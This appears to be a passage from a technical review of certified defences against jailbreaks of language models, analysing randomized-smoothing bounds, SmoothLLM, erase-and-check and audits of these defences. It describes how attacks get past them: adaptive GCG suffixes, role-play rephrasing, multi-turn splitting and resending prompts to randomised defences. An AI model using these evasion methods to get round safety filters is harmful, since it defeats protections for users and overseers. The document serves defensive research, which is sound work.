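A larger radius isn't always better, because a few edits can change the right answer. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose removal takes away the meaning on which the correct answer depends. Anyone allowed K edits can remove all of those tokens, and a judge who is always right must then change their answer. The judge's answer can therefore stay the same for at most K − 1 edits, a limit Chen and colleagues call the Human Bound. In "the film was not good", K is 1, so no correct judge can give the same answer for every one-word edit.

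This limit applies to a correct judge, and to a detector only if it agrees with the judge on every text within the detector's certified radius. A detector that disagrees may keep flagging a request after the harmful meaning has gone. If its certified radius is K or more, it is certain to flag at least one harmless text, because the radius contains one.

This may have happened in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They estimated K for each of their 50 harmful requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. Most of their detectors had smaller average radii, but the Llama-3 detector averaged 2.76 when GPT-4o filled in the masks, so its radius must have exceeded the estimate of K − 1 on at least one request. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from its context even after the critical words have changed. The estimate of K could also be too low for some requests.

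Other estimates may be too high. Chen and colleagues illustrate K = 2 with a request that may require both a harmful action and a target. But if the request is harmful only when it contains both, removing either one makes it harmless, so K is 1. K is 2 only if the request stays harmful after any single word is removed. In a request for help to "threaten and insult" someone, for example, either verb would be enough to make the request harmful.

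Replacing a word can also change a request's meaning more than removing it. Changing "hack" to "log" makes a request to hack into a corporate network harmless. A gap in place of "hack" would still look suspicious, so an annotator who imagines words being blanked out could easily set K too high. If "hack" is a single token, a detector with a certified radius of 1 on this request is guaranteed to flag an innocent question about logging in.

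Chen and colleagues also certified detectors against changes to individual characters, using random character changes as the noise. The average radii ranged from 2.25 characters for Vicuna-7B to 3.84 for GPT-4o, and the annotated limit averaged 4.04. On these short requests, the radius could not be much larger and still be correct.

### Noise that hides the critical words

Masking at random takes no account of which words matter. If each token has a probability β of being masked, all K critical tokens disappear together in a share β^K of the copies. Suppose the detector finds the request harmless in those copies. Even if it flags every other copy, its clean vote share is at most

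p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting limit on the radius the Bayesian Bound. They calculate it for random replacement, but it is easier to follow with masking. Putting the largest possible p_A into the masking certificate gives a guaranteed vote share after d substitutions of

(1 − β^K) − (1 − β^d) = β^d − β^K.

This falls to zero when d reaches K, so the certified radius is always smaller than K, however low the decision threshold.

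With K = 2 and a masking rate of 25%, masking hides both critical words in 6.25% of the copies, so the clean vote share is at most 93.75%. One substitution reduces the guaranteed share to 18.75%, and a second reduces it to zero. The certified radius is 1 if the threshold is below 18.75%, as it is for Chen and colleagues' detectors, and 0 under a majority vote.

Changing the masking rate doesn't remove the limit on what a majority vote can certify. With K = 2, the guaranteed share after one substitution is β − β², which is never more than 25%. One substitution first becomes certifiable at K = 5, where a masking rate of about 67% guarantees 53.5%. For larger K, a majority vote can certify edits to at most about 23% of the critical tokens under this formula, even with the best masking rate. Random deletion has the same limit because its general certificate uses the same formula.

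The argument holds only if the detector needs evidence to flag a request. It doesn't apply to the "safe" verdict of a detector that calls unclear requests safe, since that detector can vote "safe" on a blank copy. It also fails if a denoiser correctly fills in the missing words, because the detector then flags copies that had lost the critical words. These extra flags raise the clean vote share and the radius, but may also cause more false alarms.

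Masking important words less often would raise the clean vote share without any guessing. But an attacker who changes words may also change which ones the system treats as important. The original and attacked texts would then produce the same damaged copy with different probabilities, and the simple proof would no longer work. AdaptDel solved a milder version of this problem, in which the deletion rate depends only on the text's length. Chen and colleagues regard noise that depends on the words themselves as an open problem.

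### Repeating the same request

To see how the limits grow with longer prompts, Chen and colleagues wrote out each harmful request once, twice, three times and five times in a row. They multiplied K by the number of repetitions, since an attacker would have to make every repetition harmless. The table gives averages, in tokens, for the Llama-3-8B detector. The noise limit is the Bayesian Bound for random replacement at a rate of 25%.

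| Repetitions | Annotated K − 1 | Noise limit | Random replacement, 25% | Masking, 25% | Masking, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 | 5.90 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 | 6.84 | 3.88 |

The noise limit is almost the same as the annotated limit with one repetition, but little more than half as large with five. The certificate for random replacement stays within 1.34 tokens of the noise limit throughout, so a better detector could add only about one token to the radius. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the widening gap comes from smoothing itself, not from how they calculate the certificate, and the figures support this.

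Their explanation for the gap is less convincing because it contradicts their own formula. They argue that noise becomes more likely to remove the necessary information as the request gets longer, but under the formula it becomes less likely. At a rate of 25%, the noise hits all the critical tokens in 1.6% of the copies when there are three, but in only about one copy in a billion when there are 15.

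The noise limit levels off because each masking rate puts a ceiling on the radius, even for a perfect classifier. With Chen and colleagues' threshold, the ceiling for masking is seven tokens at a 25% rate, and five repetitions bring the average radius to 6.84. At a 10% rate the ceiling is four tokens, and the radius hardly changes after the second repetition. Random replacement can slightly exceed the masking ceiling when almost every copy gets the same vote, which is how the noise limit reaches 7.96.

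A higher masking rate would raise the limit. For a prompt with 15 critical tokens, the formula β^d − β^K gives a maximum radius of 7 at a masking rate of 25% and 13 at 50%. The noise limit in the table therefore applies to one setting, not to smoothing in general. Whether a detector could approach the higher limit depends on how well it works when more tokens are masked.

All the annotated figures depend on Chen and colleagues' single estimate of K for each request. No independent annotators checked these estimates, so we don't know how much another person's would differ. Repeated requests are also artificial. An ordinary long prompt may contain one harmful sentence among many harmless ones, and K is then no larger than for that sentence alone. K rises with redundancy, so a longer text has a higher K only if the evidence for the answer recurs.

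### Adding words back to an explanation

Research on explaining model predictions has found a similar limit. A feature attribution method picks out the words or parts of an image that mattered most to a model's answer. One way to test the explanation is to show the model only those features and hide the rest. The explanation is stable if adding back a few of the hidden features doesn't change the answer.

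Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, guarantee stability by averaging a model's scores over randomly masked copies. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ. Adding back one feature affects only the copies that keep it, so it changes the score of each possible answer by at most λ. After r additions, the leading answer may have lost λr and the runner-up may have gained λr. The leader is therefore safe for up to

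r = (leader's score − runner-up's score) / 2λ

additions. The difference between the scores can't exceed 1, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2λ). Certifying even one feature requires hiding at least half of them. Keeping a quarter of the features allows a radius of 2, and keeping an eighth allows 4.

The masking ceiling for a majority vote is slightly higher in the last case, at 5. Xue and colleagues' bound is lower because it counts a copy twice if the copy keeps two of the added features, but it remains valid when the masks for different features depend on one another. Xue and colleagues can therefore generate every mask from a single random number, which leaves only 64 possible masks, and run the model on all 64. The average is then exact, so their certificates carry no risk of sampling error.

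These certificates cover a much weaker kind of change than the token certificates do, because adding back a hidden feature only reveals part of the original input, whereas an attacker can write new words. Even so, the radii are small. Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches, so a radius of 4 covers about 6% of the image. When they ran an attack to find harmful additions, the answer often survived additions of up to half the patches. They take this as a sign that the certificates are conservative, which is probably true, although a stronger attack might find smaller additions that change the answer.

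### Estimating the effect of random additions

Jin and colleagues avoid the 1/(2λ) limit by asking for less. Their measure, soft stability, is the share of random additions that leave the answer unchanged. They draw random sets of up to r hidden features, add each set to the explanation and count how often the model gives the same answer. For an estimate within ε of the true share, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need

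N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε and δ both at 0.1, this comes to 150. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model, the length of the input or the number of features added. The method also needs no smoothing, so it works on the original model.

Explanations that look alike can differ in soft stability. In an example from DebugML, a blog about the work, two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, picked out similar parts of the same image. When up to two features were added at random, the answer stayed the same 37% of the time for LIME's explanation and 76% for SHAP's. The differences between attribution methods were less clear for RoBERTa, the only language model Jin and colleagues tested.

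High soft stability does not protect against an adversary. Suppose an explanation hides 40 words, and the model changes its answer only if two particular words reappear together. There are 821 ways to add back two words or fewer, and only one changes the answer, so the true stability is 99.9%. A test with 150 random samples misses the harmful pair 83% of the time, but an adversary who knows the pair can change the answer every time. Taking more samples would only bring the estimate closer to 99.9%, which is the correct figure for random additions.

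Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, which means that no addition within the radius changes the answer. But their theorem only bounds the share of random additions that would change the answer, and only with a given confidence. For example, if 22 random additions all leave the answer unchanged, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of random additions would change it. They acknowledge that their certificates are statistical rather than adversarial, and that this may not be enough in high-stakes settings.

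Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, which keeps at least half the features, usually made answers more stable with little loss of accuracy. Heavier smoothing lowered accuracy significantly. RoBERTa and the Vision Transformer, an image model, lost accuracy more gradually than the older ResNet image models, which Jin and colleagues attribute to random masking in the transformers' training. Xue and colleagues saw the same contrast between model types. They describe the overall loss of accuracy as small, but they had fine-tuned each model on masked inputs for every value of λ. Mild smoothing can certify at most one added feature, so a larger guarantee from Xue and colleagues' method requires heavier smoothing, with its greater loss of accuracy.

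Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on soft stability. If the bound is 60% for the original model, smoothing that keeps half the features raises it to 80%. The proof assumes that the model's distance from its decision boundary stays fixed, but smoothing can reduce that distance. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that every smoothed model is more stable than the original.

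### Whether longer texts are harder to certify

For images, a well-known limit on smoothing depends on the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues' certificate limits the total distance between the original and attacked images. If an attacker changes all n pixel values equally, a radius of R allows a change of only R/√n to each, so the permitted change per pixel shrinks as the resolution rises unless R also grows.

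This limit doesn't carry over directly to token edits, because Chen and colleagues' certificates for both masking and random replacement depend on how many tokens the attacker changes, not on the length of the text. At the same clean vote share and masking rate, two substitutions can change as many votes in a 40-word text as in a 4,000-word one.

Length does matter if the attacker may change a fixed share of the words. To certify changes to 5% of a text by majority vote, the masks must hide all the changed words in more than half of the copies. For a 200-word text, hiding all ten changed words this often requires a masking rate of at least 93.3%, which leaves about 13 words visible. For a 1,000-word text with 50 changed words, the rate must be at least 98.6%, which leaves about 14 visible. In longer texts, the number of visible words hardly grows. A guarantee for 5% of a book would therefore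 need a classifier that almost always gives the right answer from about 14 randomly chosen words from the book.

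## Attacks and audits: whether the guarantees' assumptions hold

Some defences for language models have guarantees that depend on an assumption about the attack, for example that a few random typing errors will make the attack fail. The proof takes this assumption as given, so researchers have to test it on real attacks. Such experiments also show what happens when an attacker makes more edits than a certificate covers.

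### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early smoothing defence against jailbreaks. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes some random characters in each, and has the language model answer every copy. A judge program labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns an answer from the majority. The idea came from the observation that the nonsense suffixes produced by the GCG attack often stop working when a tenth of their characters change. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. With random replacement and more than six copies, SmoothLLM lowered both figures to below 1%.

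The guarantee assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning it works until k of its characters have changed and then always fails. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is then the chance that the random changes hit at least k of them. The table applies this formula to the average attacked prompt for Llama 2, which has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. SmoothLLM makes ten copies and replaces 16 characters in each.

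| k | One copy defeats the attack | The vote defeats the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

The vote amplifies whatever usually happens to a single copy, so it helps the attacker if the suffix usually survives.

SmoothLLM's guarantee differs from the masking and deletion certificates, which hold for any edits within the radius because they depend only on the vote for the text that the defender is certifying. SmoothLLM's formula depends on k, a property of the attacker's suffix, and nobody can measure k for a suffix that doesn't exist yet. The formula predicts how well the defence works against suffixes of known fragility, but it doesn't rule out a less fragile one.

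Robey and colleagues also attacked SmoothLLM directly. Their method can't optimise through random character changes, so they optimised against a simplified stand-in and found the resulting suffixes no stronger than ordinary ones. This result may be due more to the stand-in than to SmoothLLM's robustness. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 99% success rate against SmoothLLM on Llama-3, where four older attacks reached only 1% to 3%. At least some attacks are evidently not fragile in the way the guarantee requires.

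### Suffixes that sometimes survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the success of GCG and PAIR prompts falls as more characters change. They used Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. Success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some value of k. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacement, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

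where k is now the number of changed characters. The curve gives 4.4% after six changes and 2.0% after ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. On this curve, no value of k satisfies the original assumption.

Their version requires only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is at least (1 − ε) times the chance that the random changes hit k or more characters of the suffix. The formula for the vote stays the same. In their worked example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%, reads k = 6 from the curve, and uses ten copies to stop at least 95% of attacks. For their 240-character prompt, one copy defeats the attack about 93% of the time, so three copies would be enough by their formula.

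That calculation assumes that every suffix has the average success rate. Suppose that average is 5% on damaged copies. If each suffix succeeds on 5% of copies, a vote over ten copies stops almost all of them. But if one suffix in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, the average is still 5%, yet the vote never stops the suffix that succeeds, and an attacker who found it would keep using it.

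Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt the suffix to the copies within a single run. Part of this assumption is standard for randomised defences. However, the curve describes existing attacks, and an attacker who chose suffixes that survive random changes would produce a curve with a larger ε for the same k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not carry over to other attacks or models.

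Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, damage each copy and then rewrite it before the model answers. They report good results even against adaptive attacks. Their theorem says that a vote over N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy does so with probability at least

1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

With ten copies and an ε of 5%, each copy must lead to a refusal at least 89% of the time. The theorem doesn't show that this holds for any particular attack. To argue that enough damage will raise the refusal rate that high, Lin and colleagues assume that the rate rises by at least a fixed amount for each extra unit of damage. They call this amount a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change, so it can't guarantee any rise.

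### An audit with rephrased requests

Many jailbreaks put the harmful request into ordinary language, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, with no strange suffix. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences against such attacks on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what the data should look like if that assumption fails.

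The tests of five of the defences used a total of 100 single-message prompts, mostly from public sources. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 have their own columns because the other four models refused every prompt even without a defence, so a defence could only show a benefit on these two.

| Defence | Assumption that failed | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
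|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | A few character changes break the attack | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | Cutting the end exposes a plainly harmful request | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoising | Masking and refilling removes the attack | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | The attack is improbable text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

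A role-play request still makes sense with a few typos, and a model that fills in gaps or rewords the request tends to restore it. Cutting 10%, 30% or 50% from the end of the request did not change the success rate. The perplexity test, which is meant to detect text to which a language model assigns low probability, flagged none of 3,000 records.

The semantic smoothing result conflicts with the method's original evaluation in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2025), which reports strong robustness to both hand-written and automatic jailbreaks. The audit used different models and prompts, so both results could be right, but the method doesn't stop every hand-written attack.

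SmoothLLM did worse than no defence on two models, raising attack success by 14 points on Phi-4 and from 0% to 4% on DeepSeek-R1. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters disturb the wording that triggers a refusal but leave the request readable. The majority vote could also contribute, because an attack with a 70% chance of success on each copy of the prompt wins a vote over ten copies about 85% of the time.

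The evidence for harm is weaker than a 14-point rise suggests, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and the audit makes 30 comparisons. Some of the audit's other increases are hard to explain. For example, attack success on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, which can only block prompts and so shouldn't make a model answer one that it would otherwise refuse. The cause could be variation between runs, mistakes by the program that judged the answers, or the way the auditors implemented the defence. But attack success on Phi-4 rose under all three defences that alter the prompt and take a vote, and fell under both that only filter it, which makes a real effect more likely.

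In 283 of the audit's records, every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe. Under erase-and-check's original rule, a single flagged version is enough to reject a prompt, so these should have been the easiest to catch, but Pratap and colleagues count 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed.

The sixth defence monitors a conversation and assumes that signs of harm build up from turn to turn. The auditors tested it with requests split over four turns, each of which looked harmless. Of 6,000 conversations, 42% ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 12% of those and 15% of the rest. Pratap and colleagues list the 42% as a rise of 28.8 percentage points over no defence, but their baseline comes from single-message attacks, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the monitor helped.

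### Outside the radius

None of these jailbreaks contradicts a smoothing theorem, because none lies within a certified radius. Rephrasing the review "the film was not good" as "I would not recommend this movie to anyone" keeps much the same meaning, but the edit distance is 8, and the median certified radius for film reviews was 2 at the deletion rate that Huang and colleagues highlight. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning in a single edit, so edit distance is a poor measure of change in meaning.

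A role-play version of a harmful request can run to hundreds of words and share almost none of the original wording. The theorem's guarantee for the original request then doesn't cover the role-play version, which the smoothed model classifies by a separate vote over its own damaged copies. If the base model classifies most of those copies as harmless, smoothing makes that error more stable.

Heavier masking is not a practical way to certify a text with 200 changed words. With majority voting, it would require masking about 99.7% of the words, and a radius that large would also cover many harmless texts.

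### Attacks on the whole defence

The audit's attackers didn't know which defence they faced. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the entire defence and optimises a 20-token suffix against the complete system. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that the models still refused.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four deterministic defences | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
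| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| Random replacement, then repair | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking, then repair | 86% | 88% | 80% |

The deterministic defences, which include a perplexity filter and a safety reminder added to the prompt, had appeared to work very well in an easier test. In that test, the same attack optimised its suffixes against an undefended Llama-3, and the defended model refused 98% to 100% of the requests that used them. A high refusal rate against an attack that wasn't optimised against the defence is therefore almost no evidence of robustness.

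Chen and colleagues don't take the 62% to 88% as evidence of robustness either, because random changes hamper the attack's search. They add that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, for example by adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger. That example is less convincing here because, although such a suffix might fool a detector, the model would then refuse, and the refusal would count as a success for the defence.

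The certificates don't cover these attacks. At the 25% masking rate used in these tests, even a unanimous vote certifies at most seven substitutions, while the attacker controls 20 tokens. Moreover, the certificates apply to safety detectors, whereas the attacks targeted the models' own refusals. On this evidence, true robustness to these suffixes could be anywhere between zero and the measured figures.

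An attacker can also resend the same prompt, since a randomised defence changes it differently each time. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time. The real gain could be smaller, because some prompts may fail every time.

### Attackers who know less

Real attackers usually know less than this test assumes, and Chen and colleagues accept that a defence that fails it can still be useful. When the attacker had no access to the defence, the two methods with a repair step led the model to refuse at least 86% of requests under five of six attacks.

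The sixth attack, ICA, uses ordinary text instead of an optimised suffix. Against it, Vicuna refused 66% of requests with no defence, 30% with masking and repair, and 16% with replacement and repair. This drop in refusals is much larger than the one SmoothLLM caused on Phi-4 in the audit, and it supports the suspicion that random changes can weaken a model's refusals. However, Chen and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, so they would also have counted a confused answer to a garbled prompt as a successful attack.

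Attackers can succeed without knowing how a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden test prompt, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how the defence worked and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge.

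These results show that automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition, taken together, succeeded every time. None of the 12 defences uses smoothing, so the results don't show how well smoothing would resist either kind of attack. A person who rephrases a request doesn't need to measure the effect of each small change, so random damage may hinder people less than it hinders a search program.

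There is little evidence that deployed systems use randomised smoothing. Slides from a 2025 USENIX conference list it among ways to harden a model, and Pratap and colleagues say that defences that perturb a prompt and take a vote are in common use, but neither source names a product that uses it. The extra computation may be one obstacle, since SmoothLLM runs the model once for every perturbed copy of the prompt. Smoothing can also make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Robey and colleagues found that Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On another benchmark, they could avoid much of the loss by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote indicated that it was harmless, but this still requires the extra model runs.
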